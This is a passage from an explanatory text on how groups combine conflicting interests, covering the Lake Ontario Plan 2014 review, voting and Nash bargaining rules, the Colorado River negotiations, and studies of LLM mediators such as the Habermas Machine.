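In June 2014 the IJC recommended the plan to the two governments. WRVO's *IJC backs Plan 2014 to control Lake Ontario water levels* (2014) reported that boaters could expect longer seasons two years out of three, and that commissioner Dereth Glance described the plan as a balance between the existing rules and the lake's original levels. In *A wave of support for Plan 2014*, WWF-Canada welcomed the plan as a way to undo much of the damage regulation had done to the shore's environment. The plan took effect in 2017.

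### Who came round and who did not

The year before that recommendation, the IJC held public and technical hearings on the plan, including public meetings in six cities. Furber and colleagues analysed the recordings and transcripts. They placed each speaker on a scale from strongly supportive to strongly opposed, and looked for the speakers' needs and the reasons for their positions.

The first grouping of the public, by state or province, explained little about their opinions. People along the St. Lawrence River held similar views whether they lived in New York, Ontario or Quebec. Within New York, opinion depended much more on whether the speaker owned property on the lake.

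Most groups supported the plan. A speaker for a project to clean up Hamilton Harbour, on the Canadian side, said he had asked the IJC to reject Plan 2007 but now supported Plan 2014 because it came closer to the lake's natural rise and fall. Many environmental speakers had changed their positions in the same way.

The Mohawks of Akwesasne, whose territory straddles the river and the border, also supported the plan. Their support was less predictable, because they had unresolved land claims and a long-standing grievance about crossing the border within their own territory. They wanted influence over the decision and respect for their knowledge of the river. Henry Lickers, who directed the Mohawk Council's environment department, told the hearing that some of the plan's ideas had come from Akwesasne: "I think we partly penned it." In 2019 he became a commissioner of the IJC.

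The opposition came mainly from a few hundred property owners on the south shore and their local politicians. They complained about secret meetings, undisclosed data and outdated property values in the model, and said the plan put hydropower, shipping and cities downstream ahead of them. The study used muskrat lodges as a sign of healthy marshes. Some opponents thought it absurd to count muskrats and pointed out that muskrats don't pay taxes. Others said it was unfair to change the rules after people had built homes under the old ones.

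Furber and colleagues think most of these complaints were not the real cause of the opposition. Citizens' groups from the south shore had taken part in the technical work groups and still opposed the plan at the end, so more information or involvement would probably not have persuaded them. The simpler explanation is that the owners had nothing to gain, because they wanted a steady lake level and the main purpose of any new plan was to make the level vary more. The IJC had written that the existing practice "comes close to minimizing damages" for them. The old rules would stay in force until a new plan was adopted, so delay suited the owners, and by 2014 the process had taken 14 years.

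The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. The transcripts come from the end of the process, so they do not show systematically what people thought before it, and speakers at a hearing are not a random sample of residents. Furber and colleagues inferred the owners' motives from their speeches and did not interview them. Team member Murray Clamen was a former senior official of the IJC, which may have made the group more inclined to trust the IJC's account of the process. The owners could also still have been right about errors in the model, even if they had an obvious interest in blocking the plan.

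If the owners can only lose, better facilitation cannot help much, so Furber and colleagues turn to compensation. They call the owners' situation a zero-sum game, which is probably too pessimistic. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss, so fully compensating the owners would use up everything the other parties gained. On Lake Ontario the other parties might gain more than the owners lose, and could then in principle pay the owners and still be better off. But much of the gain would be healthier marshes, which do not produce money, so taxpayers would probably have to pay.

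Deciding whom to pay would be awkward too. Some people had built on the shore during the study, when the rules were already in doubt. Governments would also have to decide whether to pay for repairs after each flood or help people move away, and helping them move might anger the owners it was meant to satisfy. Furber and colleagues concluded that the environmental damage under the old rules was serious enough for the governments to adopt the plan without full agreement and deal with the owners separately.

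### High water and a second search

Lake Ontario rose to a record level in 2017, the year the plan took effect, and broke that record in 2019. Many people on the south shore must have seen this as the disaster they had predicted. In May 2019, newly appointed commissioners toured the affected areas, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *New IJC members say 'Plan 2014' isn't changing soon, flooding to continue* (2019). The magazine Ontario Out of Doors reported that several shoreline groups had sued the IJC over the floods.

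The timing alone cannot show whether the plan was to blame, because both years were also extremely wet. A fair test would be to run the 2017 and 2019 inflows through the model under the old and new rules and compare the lake levels. The IJC maintains that no plan could have prevented the high water. It has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible given the size of the lake.

The IJC originally planned to review Plan 2014 within 15 years, but in 2020 it ordered an early review under its Great Lakes–St. Lawrence River Adaptive Management (GLAM) Committee, whose members are mainly government scientists and engineers, with some outside specialists. Phase 1, which ended in November 2021, dealt with emergencies. The International Lake Ontario–St. Lawrence River Board, which oversees the dam's operation, may depart from the plan when the lake reaches certain trigger levels. The committee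 gave the Board better information about who would be harmed by a higher or lower flow. Phase 2 examined the plan's rules.

The IJC's *Phase 2 Strategy* (2026) describes a process much like many-objective search. One team prepared sequences of future water supply and ice conditions. Another simulated how modified rules would change levels and flows, and a third estimated the effects on people and wildlife. A fourth compared the plans, using criteria that the committee had worked out with the Board. An 18-member Public Advisory Group commented throughout. Its members were volunteers from shoreline communities, businesses, farming, local government, environmental groups and an Indigenous community. The strategy does not explain to what extent the modified plans were generated by an algorithm rather than by the committee's experts.

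The full model simulates conditions week by week over 60 years on a detailed map, and can take several days to run a single plan. At three days each, 3,000 plans would take one computer about 25 years. The committee therefore screened thousands of modified plans with 13 simplified indicators, such as buildings at risk of flooding, marina operations, pike spawning grounds and muskrat lodges. It ran only the most promising plans through the full model, which had a larger set of detailed indicators.

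Screening plans with simplified indicators saves a great deal of time, but a plan that fails the screening never gets the detailed test. The committee derived the simplified indicators from the full model, which reduces the risk of rejecting a good plan. The risk remains for objectives that only the detailed indicators cover.

### Floods and wild rice

The committee also changed how the model counts flood damage. According to the IJC's *Performance Indicators*, the earlier indicator counted a building as damaged only when water reached the first floor. Experience over the past decade had shown that owners can lose road access or the use of their septic systems well before that. The new indicator also counts a building when water reaches its foundation, and the model can now simulate the water level around each building in the basin.

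This can change how plans compare. Suppose water reaches the foundations of 40 houses every third spring under one plan and every tenth spring under another, and neither plan floods a first floor. The two plans would score the same on the old indicator, although the owners of those houses would prefer the second.

The new indicator also makes the owners' 2013 complaints that the model misjudged their losses look more reasonable. Furber and colleagues had treated these complaints largely as a by-product of the owners' opposition. The owners' main objection about the numbers concerned property values rather than foundations, so the indicator does not prove them right on that point, but the earlier model did miss some of the harm they suffered. Planners should probably check a complaint about a model even when the people making it have an obvious motive.

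The committee also added an indicator for wild rice, because the plant is a spiritual and cultural staple for some Indigenous communities around the basin. Before then, a plan could have damaged the rice without scoring any lower. The indicator shows how a plan might affect the plant, but it doesn't measure what losing the rice would mean to a community that harvests it.

The IJC lists wild rice among the detailed indicators but not among the simplified ones. If it was missing from the quick screening, the committee could have dropped a plan that was good for the rice before anyone estimated the benefit. The same may be true of flooded roads and lost farm production.

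### No easy improvement

The committee tried changing nearly every aspect of the outflow rules. Whenever a modified plan significantly improved on Plan 2014 for one group or area, it caused problems for somebody else, and no modified plan performed best under all water supply conditions. Bevacqua adds in *Lake Ontario-St. Lawrence River Review Nearing End*, an article for the IJC's newsletter, that some changes would marginally reduce flooding in certain areas but none would eliminate it. Rain, snowmelt and sustained winds affect water levels far more than the dam does.

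Plan 2014 is close to Pareto-efficient among the plans the committee tried, so the south shore's losses are not simply the result of careless design. That doesn't make the plan fair, since an efficient plan can still put most of the losses on one group. Efficiency is also a fairly easy standard to meet with 13 indicators, because almost any change is likely to make at least one of them worse. It also takes judgement to decide how large a gain counts as "significant" and how large a loss counts as a problem.

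The search covered only rules for releasing water, so it could not have found solutions such as raising houses, moving septic systems or buying out the most exposed owners. If better release rules can bring the owners only marginal relief, the case for considering these measures, and compensation, is stronger than it was in 2013.

The decision has taken longer than the IJC planned. Under the timetable in the IJC's *Phase 2*, the committee would advise the Board by the end of 2024, and the Board would recommend any changes in spring 2025. According to the IJC's *Phase 2 Overview* (2026), the committee has reported its findings, but in June 2026 the Board still had to take public comments and make its recommendations. The commissioners will then hold their own consultation before deciding whether to change the plan. They will also consider whether the two governments need to agree. As of June,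 Plan 2014 remained in force unchanged.

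## Combining interests by formula or by bargaining

A search like the one on Lake Ontario can leave a group with several efficient plans and no obvious way to choose among them. The IJC's commissioners use their own judgement after consulting everyone. A group without such a body can agree on a formula or bargain until all its members accept the same plan.

### Three rules and three winners

The four plans for one reservoir show how much depends on the formula.

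| Plan | Irrigators | Town | Fishers | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 10 | 190 | 80,000 | 10 |
| B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 180 | 210,000 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 90 | 185 | 198,000 | 40 |
| D | 55 | 55 | 55 | 165 | 166,375 | 55 |

A has the highest sum, B the highest product and D the highest minimum. C loses under all three rules, but it won earlier with the swing weights, so each of the four plans can win under a defensible formula.

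Adding the scores expresses the utilitarian idea that a benefit counts the same whoever receives it. A leaves the fishers with almost nothing, but the others' gains make up for that loss in the total.

Multiplying the scores rewards proportional gains. Moving from A to B lowers the irrigators' score by 30% and the town's by 25%, but it multiplies the fishers' score by five, so the product rises. Multiplying also avoids part of the problem of comparing one person's points with another's. If a fisher's point is worth one and a half of anyone else's, C has the highest sum, at 230, but every product rises by half, so B still has the highest product.

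Choosing the option with the highest minimum score protects whoever is worst off. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar idea in 1971, though for the basic institutions of a society, not single decisions about a reservoir. This rule can leave the other parties with much less than they would get under another option. Even if B gave the irrigators and the town 100 points each, D would still win because the fishers would get 50 points under B and 55 under D.

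Once the parties have seen the table, choosing a rule amounts to choosing a plan. The irrigators and the town would argue for the sum. The fishers, who do better under D than under A or B, would argue for the minimum. The parties could probably agree on a rule more easily before anyone knows the scores.

### Arrow's theorem

Parties who distrust the scores can rank the plans instead. Under the Borda rule, each party gives 3 points to its first choice of the four plans, 2 to its second, 1 to its third and 0 to its last. Plans that tie share the points. Plan A gets 6 points, B gets 5, and C and D get 3.5 each.

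In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every rule of this kind has a flaw. His theorem applies when there are at least three plans and the rule has to turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. He asked for three more things:

- If everyone prefers one plan to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's order of two plans depends only on how each party orders those two.
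- No party is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

No rule can do all of this. Majority votes between pairs of plans can fail to give a consistent ranking. If the irrigators rank three plans X, Y, Z, the town ranks them Y, Z, X, and the fishers rank them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

The Borda rule breaks the condition about pairs. Suppose the fishers move B from third place to first, so that their ranking is B, C, D, A. They still prefer B to A, and nobody else has changed their ranking, but B now beats A by 7 points to 6.

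The theorem covers only rules that use rankings. It does not apply to the sum and the product, which use scores, but scores bring their own problems. The theorem also assumes that the parties may rank the plans in any order. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that majority voting works well when the plans lie along a line and people like them less the further they are from their favourite. The reservoir plans roughly fit this pattern in the order A, B, D, C. Plan A then wins every vote because the irrigators and the town both like it best. This result is consistent, but it still gives the fishers only 10 points.

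### When exaggeration pays

The fishers might have put B first as a trick. They actually like C best, but under the Borda rule the false ranking gets them 50 points instead of 10.

Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that no reasonable voting rule can prevent such tricks. Under any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, a party can sometimes do better by misreporting, provided that at least three plans can win, the parties may have any rankings, and no party is a dictator. Gibbard's argument also covers rules that use scores.

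Under the sum rule, the fishers could report 0 for A instead of 10, and 100 for C instead of 90. A's total drops to 180, and C wins with 195. The fishers then get an option they actually value at 90 instead of one they value at 10. The other rules can also be manipulated. Under the highest minimum, the irrigators could report 45 for D instead of 55, which makes B the winner and gives them 70. Under the product rule, any group can veto an option by scoring it 0.

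The trick is less useful when everyone tries it. If the irrigators give A 100 and everything else 0, while the fishers do the opposite, their scores cancel out and the town's scores determine the winner, which is again A.

The theorem does not show how often misreporting benefits a party. To gain from it, a party needs a fair idea of what the others will report. A party that has negotiated in the same basin for years probably has that, and software can then find the best misreport in moments.

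Economists have designed payments that remove the temptation to exaggerate under a sum rule, by charging each party for the loss its scores cause the others. Plan A gives the irrigators and the town 180 points together, and plan C gives them 95. Fishers whose scores changed the choice from A to C would therefore owe the value of 85 points and gain only 80. But someone would have to put a price on a point, and poor fishers might not be able to pay for a plan they badly needed. A simpler precaution is to base the scores on measured indicators where possible, since the number of days of environmental flow is harder to exaggerate than how much someone minds losing them.

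### Bargaining from a fallback

Even a formula applied honestly may pick a plan that someone refuses to accept. The irrigators have no reason to sign a deal that leaves them worse off than their fallback, which is what they would get without an agreement.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula that takes this into account. It selects the plan with the highest product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks:

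N(a) = (u₁(a) − d₁) × (u₂(a) − d₂) × (u₃(a) − d₃)

Here uᵢ(a) is party i's score for plan a, and dᵢ is its fallback. A plan that leaves any party below its fallback is out. Suppose the irrigators' fallback is 60, the town's is 40 and the fishers' is 5. C and D are out because they give the irrigators only 40 and 55. The product for A is 40 × 40 × 5, or 8,000, and for B it is 10 × 20 × 45, or 9,000, so B wins. Small changes in the fallbacks can reverse this:

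| Irrigators' fallback | Town's fallback | Fishers' fallback | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 5 | 8,000 | 9,000 | B |
| 65 | 40 | 5 | 7,000 | 4,500 | A |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 16,000 | 10,000 | A |
| 60 | 40 | 20 | Out | 6,000 | B |

Nash showed that only this formula meets four conditions: the outcome is efficient, parties in identical positions do equally well, changing the scale on which one party scores the plans does not affect the outcome, and removing a plan that would not have won does not change the winner. His proof assumes that the parties can also mix plans, for example by drawing lots between A and C, so it is only a guide when they must choose one of four separate plans.

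The third row shows why many people would not call the result fair. When the fishers become more desperate, the formula switches from a plan that gives them 50 points to one that gives them 10. Rawls objected to this kind of solution because it rewards parties according to what they can threaten. It is more plausible as a prediction of what hard bargaining produces, because a party with a strong fallback can wait, as the south-shore owners did on Lake Ontario and as the chief of a national park could in one of the Thai companion-modelling projects.

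Fallbacks are also easy to misstate. Irrigators whose true fallback is 60 gain 30 points if they convince everyone that it is 65. A decision-support tool can help by simulating what happens without an agreement, so the parties do not have to rely on each other's claims.

The last row suggests that a guaranteed minimum flow might help the fishers more than a better formula. If a court or a law guaranteed them a flow worth 20 points, A would be ruled out, and B would be the only plan that all three parties could accept.

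### A reward function for each party

*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) builds several of these rules into one AI system. An ordinary lending model predicts whether an applicant will repay. The paper's system adds a reward function for each party, which scores every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. Machine learning can estimate each function from scores that party gave in other cases.

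The system then calculates what each party can expect from each action:

Expected reward = Σ (probability of an outcome × the party's score for that action and outcome)

Suppose a loan has a 70% chance of full repayment, a 20% chance of partial repayment and a 10% chance of none, and the bank scores these outcomes 1, 0.4 and 0. The bank's expected reward from granting the loan is 0.78. A compromise rule then chooses an action based on all the parties' expected rewards.

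Vineis and colleagues compared five such rules, including the highest minimum and Nash bargaining. Proportional fairness, in its usual form, picks the action with the highest product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution aims to give each party the same share of the most it could gain. Compromise programming picks the action closest to an imaginary one that gives everybody their best result. At the reservoir, it would pick B.

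One case study used real loan records. The system could grant a loan, grant a smaller one or refuse, and the parties were the bank, the applicant and a regulator. The other used data from a randomised trial of home visits to infants. The choice was whether a family should get the visits, and the parties were the healthcare provider, a policymaker and the parent. In the lending case, purely predictive strategies did well on accuracy, but the compromise rules generally did better on measures such as equal treatment of different groups. Better predictions raised accuracy and profit for the strategies with a single goal, but did not clearly change how the compromise rules compared.

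No bank, borrower or parent took part in these tests. The researchers wrote the reward functions from simple assumptions about what each party wants and added random noise. The simulated regulator's reward function favored fair access to credit, so it is not surprising that including the regulator made lending fairer. The researchers also assumed that the parties report their preferences honestly and left strategic misreporting to future work.

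The system also has to choose among the compromise rules. The user gives weights to measures such as accuracy, profit and fairness, and the system selects the rule with the highest weighted total. This choice is itself made by the sum rule, and whoever sets the weights has a large say in which idea of fairness the system applies. The system also rescales each measure so that the worst strategy gets 0 and the best gets 1. Adding a very poor strategy to the comparison can therefore change which of the others ranks first.

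### Models that voted on food donations

An earlier project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), did involve real stakeholders, from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives for the volunteers.

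The researchers built a model of each participant's views. Each person answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since they last received a donation. Software then found weights for these factors that fitted the person's answers.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules and chose whether those rules or their trained model should represent them. Ten chose the model and five chose their rules. Lee and colleagues tested both versions on 50 new questions. Across the 14 people with full results, the trained models matched an average of 83% of answers and the handwritten rules 78%. One volunteer's trained model matched only 56%, barely better than chance. A man who ran a shelter and food pantry preferred his own rules, which matched 76% of his answers,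 to a trained model that matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles, not from a series of individual cases.

For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. A dispatcher saw the top twelve organisations, with an explanation of each, and made the final choice. Almost all participants wanted the weight of a vote to depend on the voter's role. On average, they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about three times the voting power of each of the five people from recipient organisations who finished the study.

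In a test on past donations, the system distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. The test does not show how dispatchers would use the recommendations on a busy day. The participants who had models had inspected and approved them, but the people who ate the food had none. The researchers thought these people knew too little about how the service worked, and the charity did not have their contact details, so staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them.

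*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, a later paper, uses school assignment to argue that relying on individual preferences may hold back distributive justice. A family can rank the schools on offer, for instance, but cannot use the ranking to ask for better ones. Similarly, a food pantry could help decide where the donations went, but not whether the charity should pay drivers to reach more distant areas.

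*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a newer voting system, which a public funding committee in Winterthur, Switzerland, used in 2025. People gave points to proposals, and small groups assessed the proposals against goals they had defined together. The system converted the points and assessments into virtual money and gave voters receipts. It extends the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project when its supporters can jointly pay for it. A minority can then fund some of what it wants even if the majority wants other things. This method suits a budget with many small projects better than a reservoir, which can have only one operating rule at a time.

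### The Colorado River

Negotiations over the Colorado River show how hard it is to reach a deal when the parties disagree about their fallbacks. The river supplies about 40 million people in seven US states, as well as part of Mexico. The current rules for its two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, date from 2007 and expire at the end of 2026.

The 1922 Colorado River Compact allots 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the four upstream states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the three downstream states. An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres. According to *Arizona joins Nevada to fight federal Colorado River plan* (Casanova, 2026), California gets 4.4 million acre-feet of the downstream share, Arizona 2.8 million and Nevada 300,000. The river no longer carries enough water to supply all these amounts.

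If the states cannot agree, legal priorities strongly affect who loses water. Snider (2026) reported in *Interior advances Colorado River plan with 'draconian' cuts for Arizona* that Arizona is first in line for cuts. The order dates from 1968, when Congress approved the canal that now supplies Phoenix and Tucson but gave California's share priority over it in a shortage. California therefore has a much stronger fallback than Arizona.

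The upstream states' fallback is harder to estimate because the Supreme Court has never settled a dispute over what the compact requires of them. Under the compact, they must not cause the river's flow to the downstream states to drop below 75 million acre-feet over any ten-year period. The downstream states treat this as a duty to deliver the water. The upstream states say they would break the rule only if their own use, not a warming climate, reduced the flow.

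This kind of uncertainty can prevent a deal that would leave everyone better off. Suppose two sides dispute a million acre-feet, and each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning it all in court. Each expects 700,000 from a lawsuit, and no division of a million can give them both that much. If each side also treats the cost and risk of a lawsuit as a loss of 250,000, its fallback drops to 450,000 and a deal becomes possible. In KUER's *'Everybody loses' if Colordao River compact heads to Supreme Court, experts say* (2026), Anne Castle, a former chair of the Upper Colorado River Commission, calls it "very risky business" to leave such decisions to nine justices who know little about the river.

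A lack of modelling was probably not the main obstacle. The US Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the major dams, has long used the Colorado River Simulation System to project reservoir levels under different rules. For these negotiations it also put a tool online that let states, tribes and other groups design their own rules and test them against many possible futures. The tool's approach is close to the robust search used elsewhere. It gave the parties a common basis for discussing shortages, but no simulation of the river could predict how judges would interpret the compact.

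In June 2026 the Bureau announced that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states did not agree, as Myskow reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (2026). The downstream states had already offered specific cuts for two years, some in return for federal money, and California's negotiator argued that the upstream states should share the cuts. The final plan, published on 31 July, left the main disputes open and provided for new operating rules every two years. According to Hager's *There's a new Colorado River plan after years of negotiations* (2026), it spared the upstream states mandatory cuts for now.

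If the upstream states expected this, they had little reason to offer much. That explanation may be too simple, because they could still lose a case over the compact, and they argue that dry years already reduce their supply.

In August the Department of the Interior, which oversees the Bureau, set the rules for 2027 and 2028. The department's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) reported that the two reservoirs together held less water than at any time since Lake Powell began to fill in 1963. Arizona will lose 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27% of its supply, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). Hager's *A new Colorado River plan is here* (2026) reported that cities around Phoenix and Tucson will bear the heaviest cuts.

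Nevada sued several federal agencies in late August, arguing that the plan places too much of the burden on the downstream states. Arizona asked to join the case on 16 October. By 6 November the federal government had requested more time to respond, according to *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit* (Klepp, 2026). Meanwhile, the United States and Mexico had signed a separate agreement on Mexico's part of the river, according to *U.S. and Mexico strike Colorado River deal* (Winslow, 2026).

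The federal framework still allows the seven states to reach their own deal. A ruling for Nevada and Arizona could improve the downstream states' position if talks fail, which would give the upstream states more reason to compromise. If the courts uphold the plan, the upstream states can wait at least until the next two-year rules.

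## AI as mediator and as negotiator

The states on the Colorado River bargained through human negotiators and still have no deal. An LLM could join talks like these as a mediator or as a negotiating agent. A mediator works for the whole group, collecting each party's views and suggesting terms that everyone might accept. A negotiating agent works for one party and tries to get that party the best terms it can. The roles differ most in how the LLM uses confidential information. If the fishers at the reservoir tell a mediator that they could accept 40 fewer days of environmental flow, the mediator may find a deal that nobody had thought of, but if the irrigators' agent learns this, the fishers will probably lose the 40 days and get nothing in return.

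### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which a team based mainly at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in the UK on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants deal with the software privately and never talk to each other. A group of about five people goes through these steps for each question:

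1. Each person writes a short opinion, with reasons.
2. An LLM drafts many candidate statements for the whole group.
3. A second LLM, trained on how earlier participants ranked such statements, predicts how each person would rank the candidates.
4. The software counts the predicted rankings as votes. Its voting rule keeps near-identical statements from splitting the vote.
5. The participants rank the leading statements themselves, which decides the winner.
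6. Each person writes a criticism of the winning statement.
7. The LLMs use the criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way. The participants vote again, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The software writes its statements within seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people and used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues put 439 people into 75 groups and made one member of each group the mediator, with some training and a bonus for every winning statement. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%, a modest lead over amateur mediators. Outside raters found the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly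 the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

The criticism step seems to help. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original about two-thirds of the time. In a separate test, groups ranked revisions based on their criticisms above revisions made without them.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20, or 60. The average rose by about 8 points after mediation. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in about every five discussions. Agreement did not rise when people only read each other's opinions. But opinions converged in a similar way when participants had chosen a human mediator's statement over the AI's, so the procedure may matter more than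 who writes the statement.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, according to software that measured how close the texts were in meaning. Even so, support for the majority's side grew in 29–32% of discussions, while support for the minority's side grew in only 20–26%.

The team repeated the exercise with a representative sample of 200 UK residents, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Agreement rose again, although opinions on Brexit did not change. A replication by researchers with no stake in the system would be more persuasive, especially if the participants had something to lose.

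### Critics and successors

Some critics object to the goal itself, so better software would not answer their objections. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises two such critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that maximising consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of goal, training data and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for.

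*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) allows for a less ambitious kind of common ground: a statement of where the group agrees and where it still disagrees. Such a statement would probably be more useful at the reservoir than a paragraph everyone can sign.

They also propose a way to include 1,000 people. The software would first find common ground at 100 virtual tables of ten, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statements at every level. A small group's concern could still be lost in the first round. If ten fishers sit at ten different tables, each is outnumbered nine to one, and their shared concern may not appear in any table's statement. If they sat together, it would at least reach the second round.

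*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, the time people spend reading, writing and coming back as a discussion develops. Each person's AI representative writes and ranks the statements instead. This saves time but reintroduces the errors of AI stand-ins, which now affect the voting as well as the opinions.

### Agreeing on a statement and agreeing on a plan

A group can endorse a statement without settling who will get less water. Suppose the software offers the reservoir's three parties these statements:

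- S: "The river should be managed fairly for everyone who depends on it."
- T: "Crops should have first call on the water in summer."
- U: "The dam should release more water for fish, even if some fields go dry."

The irrigators rank the three statements T, S, U, the fishers U, S, T, and the town S, T, U. S beats each of the others by two votes to one, although it is compatible with all four plans in the earlier table. Vague wording has an advantage whenever the specific alternatives would leave some groups worse off. Tessler and colleagues found that their statements were informative in small groups, but warn that seeking endorsement from large groups could produce bland ones.

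The UK participants also gave up nothing by endorsing a statement, whereas property owners on Lake Ontario's south shore expected any new plan to cost them money. Those owners could have agreed that wetlands matter and still opposed Plan 2014. A signed memorandum, like the one in the case from Nan, Thailand, at least gives the parties commitments they can hold each other to.

Real stakes also give people a reason to mislead the mediator. The Habermas Machine relies on participants writing what they think. An irrigator who notices that strong criticism changes the revised statement could object to points he doesn't mind. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn to manipulate the system through repeated use, and that nobody knows whether they would take part in good faith in a real political dispute. The researchers describe its output as a starting point for negotiation or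 a vote, not as binding policy.

### Dividing the water or changing the problem

In 1965, Richard Walton and Robert McKersie distinguished two parts of most negotiations. Distributive bargaining divides a fixed amount, so whatever one side gains, the other loses. Integrative bargaining changes the problem so that more than one side gains, for example by adding an option or trading one issue for another.

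Suppose irrigators and fishers are negotiating over water in April and August. Each side divides 100 points between the months according to how much it cares about each. The irrigators give 80 to August and 20 to April, and the fishers do the opposite. If they split each month's water equally, each side gets 50 points. If the irrigators take all of August's water and the fishers take all of April's, each side gets 80. If both sides gave 80 points to August, their combined score would be 100 however they divided the water, and only distributive bargaining would remain.

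Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, measure the room for such trades with this formula:

Integrative potential = 1 − (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

x and y are the lists of points that the two sides give to the issues. The formula multiplies the lists item by item, adds the products, divides the sum by the product of the lists' vector lengths, and subtracts the result from 1. This gives 1 − 3,200/6,800, or about 0.53, for the two months, and would give 0 if the two sides had identical priorities.

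People often miss such gains. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a 1996 review of 32 studies in which, in about one agreement in five, negotiators missed an outcome that both sides preferred. One reason is that each side hides its priorities for fear that the other will exploit them. A mediator that hears from each side in private could avoid this problem.

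### Do LLM mediators find these gains?

Yang and Nyarko tested an idea that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985, in which a mediator tries to improve a deal after the parties have made it. For example, a buyer with a deadline hides it while negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline and may find that the seller also wants to finish quickly.

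In one experiment, 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web address. In half the experiment, an LLM (GPT-4.1) then interviewed each side privately and proposed a new agreement, which replaced their original agreement only if both accepted. Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals, but all of them added other terms, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. People with the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it.

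Older software did much worse at helping people improve a deal they had already reached. Yang and Nyarko cite a 2016 study in which only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. That software relied on priorities people had stated before the negotiation, and people had to reopen the talks themselves. The LLM collected people's current priorities and drafted the new terms.

This is the best evidence so far that an LLM can find integrative terms, but it rests on what people said and accepted. The researchers did not score how much the new terms were worth to each side. The comparison group had no second conversation, so part of the higher satisfaction may come from the extra attention, or from hearing that a proposal would benefit both sides.

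The method would also fail to resolve the hardest part of a water dispute, which is how to divide the benefits. Suppose the parties have already signed plan A, the irrigators' favourite, which gives the fishers only 10 points. The irrigators would refuse to exchange it for B, C or D. They might agree to close the gates slowly so that fewer young fish get stranded, which could raise the fishers' score to 20. Everyone would accept that proposal, but the fishers would still have by far the worst deal. Revealing private information is also riskier in a river dispute than in a single sale, because the parties will negotiate again. If the irrigators admit this year that they can manage with less water, the other parties may use that against them when the agreement comes up for renewal.

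Hale and Gratch scored the outcomes of an experiment in which 164 people each played an online seller in an angry dispute with an LLM buyer over a basketball jersey. Some disputes had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator, and some had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see how many points each side gave to the refund, the two negative reviews and an apology.

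| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without a deal | Chances to speak used to suggest a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47% | 38% |
| Human | 50 | 58% | 7% |
| None | 59 | 54% | n/a |

The differences in the number of failed deals are small enough to be due to chance. Sellers whose priorities differed strongly from the buyer's scored higher with the AI mediator than with a human one. The two sides' combined score followed the same pattern, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). Sellers also became somewhat calmer with the AI mediator, but not with a human mediator or without a mediator.

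LLM mediators therefore suggest many trades, but there is still little evidence that these trades produce larger gains for both sides. Both experiments also involved a purchase between two parties. Decisions about a river involve more parties, and a trade that suits two of them can hurt a third.

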